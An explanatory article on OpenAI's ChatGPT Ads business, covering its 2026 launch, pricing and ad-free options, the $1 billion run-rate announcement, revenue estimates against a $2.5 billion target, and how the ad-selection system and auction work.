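# ChatGPT Ads and its $1 billion annualized revenue run rate

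## What did OpenAI announce on August 31, 2026, and what is ChatGPT Ads?

ChatGPT Ads is the advertising business of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Businesses pay OpenAI to show labeled ads to people who use ChatGPT for free or on its cheapest paid plan. The ads normally appear below the chatbot's reply and relate to the conversation. In an example from Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a person who asks how to make a Caesar salad might see an ad for salad dressing. OpenAI started testing the ads in the United States on February 9, 2026.

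On August 31, 2026, OpenAI announced in a post on its website, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), that ChatGPT Ads had reached an annualized revenue run rate of $1 billion. A run rate projects a full year's revenue from a short recent period. OpenAI said it had tens of thousands of advertisers, and that they could buy ads in more than 40 countries through its sales team, agencies or technology partners. Later that day, it opened self-serve buying, which lets businesses buy ads through software without a salesperson, across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

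OpenAI described advertising as one of four pillars of its business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for large organizations, and usage-based APIs, which let software developers run OpenAI's models and pay for what they use. The company said ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than 1 billion weekly active users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) pointed out the same day that ads were still a small part of OpenAI's total revenue. The announcement's figure of more than 40 countries is a total that includes those where ads already ran, and its more than 50 partners are technology and measurement firms that help advertisers run campaigns and count the results. The article mistakenly described these as more than 40 new countries and more than 50 brands.

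OpenAI said the business reached the $1 billion mark "less than 200 days after launch", but did not give the date. Counting from February 9, the 200th day was August 28, so the business reached the mark no later than August 27. OpenAI announced it on August 31, day 203. Self-serve buying in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa opened after the business had reached the mark, so it did not contribute to the figure.

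### How advertisers pay for online ads

Much of the announcement concerns how advertisers buy and measure their ads, and understanding it requires a few terms. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. A click occurs when the person selects the ad, which usually takes them to the advertiser's website. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants the person to take next, such as making a purchase or signing up. Most people who see an ad never click on it, and most of those who click do not buy.

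Advertisers can pay each time an ad is shown (an impression) or each time someone clicks it. CPM is the price per thousand impressions, whether or not anyone clicks (the M stands for *mille*, Latin for thousand), and CPC is the price per click. In January 2026 OpenAI was asking for a CPM of $60, about three times Meta's average, according to a report by The Information cited in Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). At that price, each impression costs the advertiser six cents. If, hypothetically, one viewer in a hundred clicked, each click would cost $6. If one in two hundred clicked, it would cost $12.

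Under CPM, the advertiser bears the risk that people ignore the ad. CPC moves that risk to the seller, who earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. Outcome-optimized bidding goes further by letting the advertiser ask for conversions, and the ad system tries to show the ad to people likely to convert. To do this, the system needs data on who bought something after leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI offers a Pixel, which reports this data from the visitor's browser, and a Conversions API, which reports it from the advertiser's server.

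In managed sales, OpenAI's staff arrange the campaign, usually for a client that commits a large budget. Self-serve buying doesn't involve OpenAI's staff, which makes it practical for a local shop or a young company with little to spend. OpenAI began with managed sales, agencies and partners, then in May 2026 introduced Ads Manager, the online tool in which advertisers set up, pay for and track their own ads. By the end of August, small and medium-sized businesses made up what the company called a material share of the business, though it gave no percentage.

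The same post shows how the product had changed since February. At the start, advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. By August 31, CPC and outcome-optimized bidding accounted for the majority of campaigns. Because that figure counts campaigns rather than dollars, a few large clients paying by the impression could still supply much of the revenue. OpenAI had also added product feeds (catalogs the system can draw on for items to advertise), targeting by place and by type of device or platform, and custom audiences, which let advertisers direct ads at groups they define.

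OpenAI cited two results as evidence that the ads work. Over 28 days, the sales attributed to one online retailer's ads were three times what the ads cost. A technology partner reported that new customers made up more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads. OpenAI selected both cases and named neither company, so they are weak evidence of what a typical advertiser gets.

### Which plans carry ads, and how users can avoid them

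ChatGPT shows ads on its Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have no ads. Plus costs $20 a month and Pro costs $200, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). The vast majority of ChatGPT's weekly users are on Free or Go, according to SiliconANGLE.

Even on those two plans, some people and some conversations are exempt. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, and it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. The February test covered only logged-in adults. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, now also mentions ads for logged-out users and says those ads must suit all ages. Under the current rules, Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history, carry no ads. Meredith's *Tech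 Matters* (2026), a newspaper column from August, said they could, so either the rule changed or the column was wrong.

Users who want no ads can pay for Plus or Pro. Free users can also turn ads off in exchange for a more limited service, which is an unusual option among large ad-supported services. In the settings menu, under "Ads controls", they choose to go ad-free and then to reduce message limits. OpenAI warns that they will get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT compiles a long report from many web sources. When these users reach a limit, ChatGPT may display a banner offering an upgrade or a return to ads.

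That trade changed in August. When the test began, every Free user had a message cap, and going ad-free lowered it. Then OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for Free and Go users from the week of August 10, subject to safeguards against abuse, while keeping limits on file uploads, images and other tools. Ad-free Free accounts still have lower limits, according to the help page, so a Free user who turns off ads now gives up unlimited text chats for a capped allowance. Engadget found that OpenAI does not publish the exact limits. The cap may hardly matter for light use. Meredith suggested going ad-free for casual questions and turning ads back on after reaching the limit, which a user can keep doing indefinitely.

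Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, do not have this switch. To avoid ads, they must either return to the Free plan and choose its ad-free version or upgrade to Plus, which costs $12 a month more.

A separate setting turns off personalization but does not remove ads. It stops OpenAI from using a person's other chats and past interactions with ads to choose which ads to show, but OpenAI still uses the current conversation.

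### From "last resort" to a line of business

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken against advertising less than two years before the company adopted it. He did so in a public interview at Harvard University's Memorial Church on May 1, 2024 (Harvard Magazine, 2024). Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as "a last resort" for OpenAI's business model, as The Irish Times recalled in *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). Some later accounts date the remark to the autumn of 2024, including Tubefilter, which gives October, but the catalog entry for the video, Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*, confirms the May date.

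In a passage quoted by Tubefilter, Altman said that ads had been important in giving the early internet a business model, but that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. A company funded by ads has advertisers as customers, and may come to put them ahead of its users. His alternative was for people who could afford ChatGPT to pay for it, which would fund a free version for everyone else.

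OpenAI gradually became more open to ads. In December 2024, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times that OpenAI would be "thoughtful about when and where" it introduced them. The company then said it had no active plans to do so, although it had recently hired advertising specialists from Google and Meta, as Abdullahi noted in *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'* (2024). Altman's tone changed too. Search Engine Land compared the older remarks with a later interview in the business newsletter Stratechery, in which Altman thought there was probably "some cool ad product" that would leave users better off, but admitted not knowing yet what it was.

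The decision came on January 16, 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced it in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), together with the arrival of the Go plan in the United States. Simo set out five principles:

- **Mission alignment:** OpenAI pursues advertising only in support of its mission, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with broadly human-level abilities) should benefit all of humanity, and to make AI more accessible.
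- **Answer independence:** Ads do not influence what ChatGPT says, and OpenAI keeps them separate from the answers and labels them.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** Users can turn off personalization and clear the data behind it, and there will always be some way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
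- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT, and it puts their trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI's principles of answer independence and long-term value respond fairly directly to Altman's 2024 objection. A company that sells ads in its chatbot has an incentive to favor advertisers in the answers and to keep people talking so that they see more ads. OpenAI promised to do neither. The incentives remain, since advertisers now pay for part of the service, and critics doubted from the start that the company would keep its promise.

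Simo wrote that OpenAI would sell ads so that more people could use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. Altman wrote on X that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay", in a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*. Five days after the announcement, Friar told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity and not only "humanity who can pay", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). When the test opened in February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) added that ads help pay for the large amount of computing infrastructure needed to keep the Free and Go plans fast and reliable.

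Reporters also saw a financial motive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the move as part of a push to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing. Goldman stressed the cost of running advanced models and cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected ads to bring in "low billions" of dollars in 2026, more than the pace it announced in August.

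The two explanations are compatible, because running a free service for a billion users is one of the costs that OpenAI has to cover. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the advertising money goes into better free access. The unlimited text chats introduced in August 2026 are the clearest improvement to the Free plan since the ads began, and they fit the company's account. But OpenAI did not mention advertising when it announced them, and it has not said whether ad revenue made them possible.

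## How fast has the revenue grown, and what does a run rate measure?

The $1 billion that OpenAI announced in August was a run rate, and the company did not publish what the ads earned in that month or any other. The only public figures on the growth are four run rates that OpenAI or its finance chief gave between March and December 2026. They show a very fast start, but the ads will almost certainly earn less than $1 billion in 2026.

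### How a run rate works

The formula for a run rate is:

annualized revenue run rate = revenue in the period × (365 ÷ days in the period)

Calculating a run rate from one month's revenue is nearly the same as multiplying that revenue by 12. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) described the August figure as current monthly ad revenue times 12. That works out to about $83 million a month, or $2.7 million a day.

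Companies can base a run rate on other periods, and some use a quarter or a single day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to comment on how it calculates the rate for the company as a whole. Because it is privately held, it does not have to publish full accounts that would let outsiders calculate it.

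The choice of period matters most when revenue is changing quickly. In the spring and summer, ChatGPT Ads revenue doubled about every seven weeks. If a business growing at that rate had a run rate of $1 billion based on its last 30 days, its run rate would be about $1.2 billion based on its last day alone and about $700 million based on its last three months. All three would be correct on the same date. A shorter period gives a growing company a higher number, but it also lets one unusual day distort the result.

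Seasonal sales cause a similar problem. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* gave the example of an ice cream brand that projects a year's sales from its July sales. The article described the measure as more useful for a young business that is growing steadily, as ChatGPT Ads was in August. A run rate may even underestimate such a business's revenue over the next twelve months, since it assumes no further growth.

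Another uncertainty is what OpenAI counts as revenue. OpenAI told AdExchanger that it excluded the free credits it had given many advertisers to spend on ChatGPT ads, which would have inflated the total. The $1 billion therefore reflects money that advertisers actually spent. The announcement did not say whether the figure includes any share that agencies or technology partners keep. Published run rates for the whole company have varied widely. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the total at $50 billion in October 2026, while earlier reports had put it at about $70 billion.

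People also mistake run rates for money already earned. In March, OpenAI said its ads had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) said OpenAI had "banked over $100 million" in those six weeks. Even if the ads had earned money at the $100 million annual rate from the first day, they would have brought in only about $11.5 million in six weeks. Since revenue started from nothing, the true amount was probably closer to $6 million.

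### From $100 million in March to $2 billion in November

Reuters reported the March figure, which came from an OpenAI spokesperson, in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (Babu, 2026). The story ran on March 26, 45 days after the ads began. The next figure was $1 billion, which the business had reached by August 27 at the latest.

Sarah Friar, the finance chief, gave two more figures at an AI industry event in early December. She said the ad business had an annualized run rate of $2 billion before the holiday period, which rose to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30 (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

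| Date | Annualized run rate | Equivalent per month | Equivalent per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 26 | $100 million | $8.3 million | $0.27 million | Babu |
| By August 27 | $1 billion | $83 million | $2.7 million | OpenAI |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $167 million | $5.5 million | EconoTimes |
| After November 30 | $3 billion | $250 million | $8.2 million | EconoTimes |

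One way to compare these stages is by how long the run rate took to double. It grew tenfold in the 154 days between March 26 and August 27. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each took roughly 46 days on average.

The next doubling, from $1 billion to $2 billion, took longer, so growth slowed in percentage terms. Friar gave no date for the $2 billion. The doubling took about nine weeks if the business reached that level by the end of October, or about twelve if it did so around November 20, the week before Thanksgiving.

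The run rate's growth in dollars sped up, from an average of about $41 million a week between March and August to about $83 million a week between late August and November 20. Young businesses often follow this pattern, because doubling a small number takes much less new revenue than doubling a large one.

The March figure covers only the United States, the one country where the ads ran at the time, while the August figure also includes revenue from other countries. OpenAI has not reported American revenue separately for August, so the American business alone may have grown more slowly than tenfold.

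OpenAI could raise ad revenue without adding users by showing ads to more of the people it already had. The spokesperson told Reuters that in March about 85% of users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. OpenAI also made the ads easier to buy. Emarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) attributed part of the growth to Ads Manager, expansion abroad, and the pay-per-click pricing that OpenAI introduced for some ads in April.

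The number of advertisers grew even faster than revenue, from just over 600 in March to tens of thousands by the end of August. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the number grew more than thirtyfold while the run rate grew tenfold, and average spending per advertiser fell from about $165,000 a year to $50,000 or less. Much of the growth came from adding smaller customers, though a few large ones may still account for much of the revenue.

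### What the Cyber Monday figure can show

Of the four rates, the $3 billion one is the least reliable guide to a normal year. Adobe, a software company that tracks online shopping, counted $15.6 billion in online sales on Cyber Monday 2026. That was 9.5% more than a year earlier and the most ever in one day, according to *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B* (Revell, 2026). Brands usually advertise more around Cyber Monday and compete for the same space, which can raise both the number of ads they buy and the price they pay.

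EconoTimes did not report which period Friar had annualized. If it was Cyber Monday alone, ChatGPT ads brought in about $8.2 million that day. A $2 billion run rate is about $5.5 million a day, so the jump to $3 billion would represent about $2.7 million of additional revenue on one day, multiplied by 365.

Given Friar's numbers, the $3 billion rate seems much more likely to be based on one or a few days of heavy shopping than on all of November. A $3 billion rate for the whole month would require $250 million in revenue. At the earlier $2 billion pace, the first 25 days would have produced about $137 million, leaving $113 million for the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. That is nearly $23 million a day, or four times the earlier pace.

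The figure shows that advertisers were willing to spend heavily on ChatGPT during a major sales event, less than ten months after the ads began. It is not known whether they kept spending at that rate. A run rate based on January, after the holiday campaigns have ended, would be a better test.

### How much the ads earned in 2026

The four run rates are enough to roughly estimate actual revenue by assuming how the rate moved between them and adding up the revenue for each period.

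Between two points, the simplest assumption for a fast-growing business is exponential growth, in which revenue rises by the same percentage every day. If the run rate grows this way from R₁ to R₂ over T years, the money earned along the way is:

revenue = T × (R₂ − R₁) ÷ ln(R₂ ÷ R₁)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the 154 days from March 26 to August 27, T is 0.42, R₁ is $100 million and R₂ is $1 billion. The average run rate is about $391 million, and multiplying it by 0.42 gives about $165 million in revenue.

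The estimate also assumes that the run rate rose in a straight line from zero on February 9 to $100 million on March 26, and that it reached $2 billion on November 20. It assumes the rate then either stayed at $2 billion until the end of the year or rose to $3 billion on November 30 and stayed there.

| Period in 2026 | Assumed run rate | Days | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 25 | Zero to $100 million | 45 | $6 million |
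| March 26 to August 26 | $100 million to $1 billion | 154 | $165 million |
| August 27 to November 19 | $1 billion to $2 billion | 85 | $336 million |
| November 20 to December 31 | $2 billion, or $3 billion from November 30 | 42 | $230 million or $318 million |
| **Total** | | **326** | **$737 million or $825 million** |

This puts 2026 revenue at roughly $0.7 to $0.8 billion. The lower total is more plausible, since the higher one requires every day in December, including those after Christmas, to match the pace of Cyber Monday. In either case, more than two thirds of the revenue comes after August 27, so the ads had earned much less by the time of the announcement than the $1 billion headline might suggest.

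Changing the assumptions does not change the estimate much. If the business reached a $2 billion run rate at the end of October instead of November 20, the total rises by about $30 million. If revenue grew linearly between the known points, the total is between $820 million and $905 million. The largest uncertainty is whether the published rates came from typical periods. If OpenAI picked unusually good weeks, actual revenue was lower.

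On August 31, Digiday estimated revenue of about $330 million for the first eight months of the year, compared with about $185 million from the method above. Digiday assumed a steady climb to a $1 billion run rate, and its result matches a straight line from zero at the start of January. But the ads did not begin until February 9, and in late March the run rate was still only a tenth of its August level. Most of the growth must therefore have come later than a straight line implies, which makes the lower estimate more likely.

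### The $2.5 billion target for 2026

OpenAI had projected $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, as the first step toward $100 billion a year by 2030, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026* (2026). The estimate of $0.7 to $0.8 billion is about 30% of that projection.

After the August announcement, commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI could still meet its 2026 target. Emarketer, a market research firm, published both views in one article. It described the target as "within closer reach" in the headline and suggested that rapid growth and holiday spending could make it more attainable. But Nate Elliot, the firm's principal analyst, said OpenAI was on course to miss its goals "by a country mile" and considered the 2026 target "all but impossible" for a business that had only just reached a $1 billion run rate eight months into the year.

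The arithmetic supports Elliot. If the run rate had kept doubling every 46 days after August 27, as it had since March, it would have reached about $6.7 billion by December 31, far above the $3 billion that Friar reported after Cyber Monday. Even then, the ads would have earned only about $1.2 billion in 2026, less than half the target.

To earn $2.5 billion by growing at a constant percentage rate from the March figure, the business would have had to double about every 38 days. Its run rate would have needed to be about $1.65 billion in late August and nearly $17 billion at the end of the year. The $1 billion run rate was therefore below the level required by constant growth.

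Digiday reached a similar conclusion with a different calculation. It estimated that OpenAI had already earned $330 million, which left nearly $2.17 billion to earn in the last four months of the year, or more than $541 million a month. To average that much, a business starting from $83 million a month would have to finish the year at about $1 billion a month, a run rate of $12 billion. Digiday's estimate of past revenue was probably too high, so OpenAI likely had even more left to earn.

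By December, the ads were too far behind to reach $2.5 billion. They had earned about $570 million by the end of November, on the estimate above, and would have needed another $1.9 billion in December. That is about $62 million a day, more than seven times the Cyber Monday pace.

The run rate of ChatGPT Ads has already passed $2.5 billion, so a headline could announce that the business had passed that figure. A business needs only $208 million in one month, or $6.8 million in one day, to report a run rate that high. The $2.5 billion target, however, was for revenue over all of 2026, including the weeks in January and February before the ads began and the months when they earned little. OpenAI's total revenue shows the same gap between run rate and annual revenue. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, Forlini noted, while the company projected about $35 billion for the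 full year, according to EconoTimes.

OpenAI did not mention the $2.5 billion target in its August announcement. A few days later, AdExchanger called it an "earlier" projection but reported no replacement. The account of Friar's remarks in December contains no new ad target either. If OpenAI has revised the figure for its investors, this coverage does not report the change.

### How the start compares with Google and Facebook

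ChatGPT Ads revenue has grown quickly, even if it falls short of an ambitious target. It reached a $1 billion run rate in under 200 days, while Google's ad business took roughly four years, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did*.

John Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, compared first-year revenue from OpenAI's ad platform with revenue from early Google and Facebook ads. Adjusted for inflation, Google collected $169 million in the year after it launched AdWords, its system for selling ads alongside search results, and Facebook collected $80 million in the first year of ads in News Feed, its main stream of posts. Battelle estimated $500 million for OpenAI, about three times Google's total and six times Facebook's (*Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, 2026).

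Battelle published that estimate in early September, and it now looks low. By the interpolation above, the ads had earned $500 million by about November 20. If they keep earning at a $2 billion annual rate until February 8, 2027, they will have earned about $950 million in their first twelve months. That would be between five and six times Google's first-year figure and nearly twelve times Facebook's.

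The main omission in these comparisons is audience size. ChatGPT had been available for more than three years and had hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI showed the first ad. Google and Facebook started selling ads when they were much smaller and had to build their audiences and ad businesses at the same time.

ChatGPT's ad revenue per user is still small. By the end of August, it had more than 1 billion weekly active users and an ad run rate of $1 billion, or less than a dollar per user per year. Excluding the minority on plans without ads would change the figure only slightly. The comparison with early Google and Facebook therefore shows how quickly OpenAI could sell ads to its existing audience, but it doesn't show that each user is worth more to advertisers than a user of those services was.

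Advertising had also moved online by the time OpenAI began selling ads. By Battelle's account, companies put less than 5% of their marketing budgets into digital advertising in 2001 and 6% in 2006, when Facebook launched News Feed. Today the share is more than 70%. The shift made a fast start easier for OpenAI than for Google and Facebook, which had to persuade many businesses to advertise online at all. OpenAI's customers already had online budgets, staff who knew how to spend them and software for tracking the results.

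Battelle argued that the same change will make later growth harder. Google and Facebook grew for years as money moved from print and television to the internet, but that move is largely over. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, now take more than half of all digital ad spending, and adding Amazon and Apple brings the share to 63%. OpenAI will have to win much of its future revenue from these companies, which have more data and experience in advertising. Battelle calculated that even if OpenAI matched Google's growth over the first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of its own projection.

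Some of the early revenue may also come from advertisers who are only testing the ads. Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker told AdExchanger that many clients see "value in being early" to ChatGPT. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, a company that measures advertising results, expected the money to stay in test budgets until firms like Lifesight had about six months of data, enough to judge the longer-term effect on sales. Revenue can grow very quickly while thousands of companies make small first purchases, but to keep growing it needs those companies to come back and spend more.

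## How does ChatGPT choose an ad, and what does the user see?

Advertisers' decisions to return after a first test depend partly on how well OpenAI matches their ads to potential customers. OpenAI explained the matching in an October 21, 2026 engineering post, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. Its ad stack, the set of programs that select and deliver ads, searches for ads that suit the conversation, removes any that aren't allowed there, and holds an auction among the rest. ChatGPT writes its reply separately, without waiting for the ad.

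### Finding ads that fit the conversation

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets a user's intent across several turns of a chat. People often explain what they want over several messages, so the last message can be misleading on its own. Suppose someone writes that six friends are coming to dinner, then that two are vegetarian, and then asks whether one large pan will be enough. A system that only looked for keywords in the last message might show an ad for frying pans, when the person is more likely to need ingredients or a meal kit.

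According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. This lets the system find a suitable ad even if the ad and the conversation have no words in common. For example, the dinner conversation could lead to an ad for "meat-free recipe boxes".

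Comparing each conversation with every ad would take too long, so OpenAI uses approximate-neighbor indexes. These organize the embeddings so that a search checks only those likely to be close to the conversation's. The search can therefore miss the best match.

Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this task interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. Language models can pick up details that comparing embeddings may miss, such as that the person has already bought the food and only needs dessert.

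According to EconoTimes, a separate auction tool, not the language model, decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays. Osmundson wrote that the model runs the auction. The two accounts are consistent if the model calls the auction tool and passes it the candidate ads.

OpenAI matches ads to conversations partly by using what advertisers submit, including the ad's title, text and landing page (the web page that opens after a click), according to its help page for advertisers. Advertisers can also add context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their product may be relevant. These hints guide the system but do not guarantee that the ad will appear in a particular conversation, so an advertiser cannot reserve a phrase such as "vegetarian dinner".

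Because the system compares meanings, one ad may not suit everyone who might buy a product. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) recommends writing many ads per product, each with a different angle. A meal-kit company could write one about saving time, another about vegetarian food and a third about cooking for a group.

The candidates then go through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Further filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, remove duplicates, and manage budgets and pacing. Pacing spreads a campaign's spending over time so the money does not run out too early. An ad that fits the conversation can still fail to appear because its campaign has used up its budget.

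### How the auction picks a winner

OpenAI calls its method for choosing ads a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a second-price auction, the winning advertiser pays only enough to beat the runner-up, which may be less than it bid. Relevance weighting means the choice depends on how well an ad fits the conversation as well as on the bid.

OpenAI does not give the formula on its help page. The following example uses a common formula from online advertising and invented numbers.

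When advertisers bid per click, the highest bid is not always worth the most to the seller, since that ad may get few clicks. Ad systems therefore usually estimate how likely a person is to click and calculate:

expected value of one showing = bid per click × predicted click rate

Suppose two advertisers compete to show an ad in the dinner conversation. One sells vegetarian meal kits. The other runs a prize draw for a new kitchen, which gets many clicks but has little to do with Saturday's dinner.

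| | Meal kits | Prize draw |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum bid per click | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Predicted click rate | 1% | 2% |
| Expected value of one showing | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| Relevance score, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected value × relevance | 3.6 cents | 2.4 cents |

If ChatGPT chose ads only by expected value, the prize draw would win despite its lower bid, because people are twice as likely to click on it. Its advertiser would pay $2 per click, since $2 × 2% equals the meal-kit company's 4 cents.

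With relevance weighting, the meal-kit company wins instead, with a score of 3.6 cents to the prize draw's 2.4 cents. It pays about $2.67 per click, the bid at which the two weighted scores would be equal.

In this example, OpenAI earns less by showing the more relevant ad. The meal kit ad brings in an average of about 2.7 cents per showing (1% × $2.67), while the prize draw ad would bring in 4 cents (2% × $2). OpenAI might recover the difference later if people who see useful ads are more likely to click on others and less likely to turn ads off. It says its system aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users. Without the actual weights, outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it gives up for relevance.

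Even with weighting, the prize draw would win if it bid more than $4.50 per click. A minimum relevance score of 0.5 would exclude it whatever it bid. OpenAI appears to use both methods, since EconoTimes describes a relevance check on each candidate and the help page describes weighting in the auction.

OpenAI has disclosed that the auction is second-price, that relevance affects the result, and that the system considers expected outcomes. The multiplication in the example is standard practice, and the 0-to-1 score is an assumption. It is also standard to compare different kinds of bids by their value per showing. A bid of $45 per thousand impressions is worth 4.5 cents per showing, which can be calculated without predicting clicks. For a campaign aimed at purchases, the system would also estimate how likely a click is to lead to one.

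When the ads began in February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. Under the current auction, a less relevant ad can win if its bid is high enough or the user is more likely to click it.

Some evidence suggests that the matching worked poorly in the summer. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported on August 12 that the ads got clicks at a reasonable rate but the problem came after the click. A system that measured only clicks would count such ads as successes. Purchase data from OpenAI's Pixel and Conversions API can help correct this. The report came out ten weeks before OpenAI's engineering post, so the matching may have improved since.

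### From the auction to the screen

The system checks the winning ad one last time and may block it if it seems inappropriate for the conversation or arrives too late to display. OpenAI runs the ad services on separate models and code from those that write the reply, so the user still gets an answer on time if the ad services are slow or fail. A later section covers whether this separation also keeps the answers independent of advertisers.

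A different model then writes a neutral introduction to the ad. The user may therefore see words from three sources: ChatGPT's reply, the introduction and the advertiser's own text.

OpenAI can also change what the advertiser submitted. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes a feature that may modify headlines, resize images, translate text or change the destination link to make an ad more relevant. It also notes that not all advertisers are comfortable with this much automated control. A bank, for instance, may have had lawyers approve the exact wording of its headline.

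### What information the system uses, and how users can limit it

ChatGPT chooses ads mainly based on the current conversation. Depending on the country and the user's settings, OpenAI may also use the user's other ChatGPT activity. In its February launch post, OpenAI listed past chats, memory (details ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations), and the ads a user has hidden or interacted with.

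The settings shown in that post had one switch for personalizing ads and another for using past chats and memory, so a user could keep some personalization without letting past chats influence the ads.

| Signal | How users can limit it |
|---|---|
| Current conversation | No switch while ads are on. Users can avoid ads with a Temporary Chat, the ad-free version of the Free plan, or a more expensive plan. |
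| Past chats and memory | Turn off their use for ads, or turn off ad personalization altogether. |
| Past interactions with ads | Turn off ad personalization, or delete the stored ad data. |

Users can also dismiss an ad, give feedback on it and find out why they saw it. An ad history lists which brands' ads appeared and when. These tools can help users who check them notice when an old chat may have influenced an ad.

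Personalization can make ads more useful or more uncomfortable. Someone who told ChatGPT about a nut allergy in March might be glad to see an ad for nut-free meal kits in October, while someone else might not expect a months-old conversation to affect an ad. Turning off personalization stops past conversations from affecting ads, but it does not make the ads generic, because the current conversation can contain a lot of detail.

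Advertisers can also limit who is eligible to see an ad, for example by location or with a custom audience. In June 2026, OpenAI updated its terms to let advertisers upload their own customer lists for targeting, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is running a mature advertising operation just 6 months after launch* (2026). A shop could use such a list to reach past customers. Unlike matching by conversation, this uses information about the person that comes from the shop rather than from ChatGPT.

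OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers, but advertisers can still learn something about them from clicks. They can add tracking codes to their links to see which ad brought a visitor to their website. If that ad was about vegetarian cooking for groups, the advertiser can guess what the conversation was about. OpenAI said in February that it would have guardrails against narrow targeting, which would limit how much an advertiser could learn this way.

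### The ad formats

The original format is a labeled card below ChatGPT's reply. In a mock-up OpenAI published in January, a card for hot sauce from a fictional grocery company appeared under recipes for a Mexican dinner party. Each card now has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link.

Over the following months, OpenAI added other formats or began testing them:

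| Date in 2026 | Format | What the user sees | Status when introduced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Single-image card | One labeled ad below a reply | US test |
| By July | Multi-advertiser placement | Ads from several businesses together | Test |
| By August 31 | Product-feed ad | An item from an advertiser's catalog | Available |
| September 16 | Sponsored Agent | A chat with a business's agent after clicking an ad | Test |
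| October 5 | Visual ad | Product images while ChatGPT generates a picture | Announced for a US test later that month |
| October 26 | Multi-image ad | Four to six square images with one shared link | Open beta |

Placing several advertisers together gives users more to compare and lets OpenAI sell more than one ad at a time. Von Hoffman wrote in *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* that it also makes the auction more competitive, which could eventually affect prices and campaign performance.

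Product feeds mainly change how an advertiser supplies ads. A feed typically lists each item's name, price, picture and link, so a shop with thousands of products doesn't have to write a separate ad for each one. OpenAI listed product feeds among its features on August 31 but did not say when it introduced them.

In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business. A meal-kit company's agent, for example, might answer questions about ingredients or delivery days. OpenAI had started testing a similar campaign type in July, according to Shopifreaks. Users need to notice that they have moved from ChatGPT's ordinary answers to a chat that a business is paying for.

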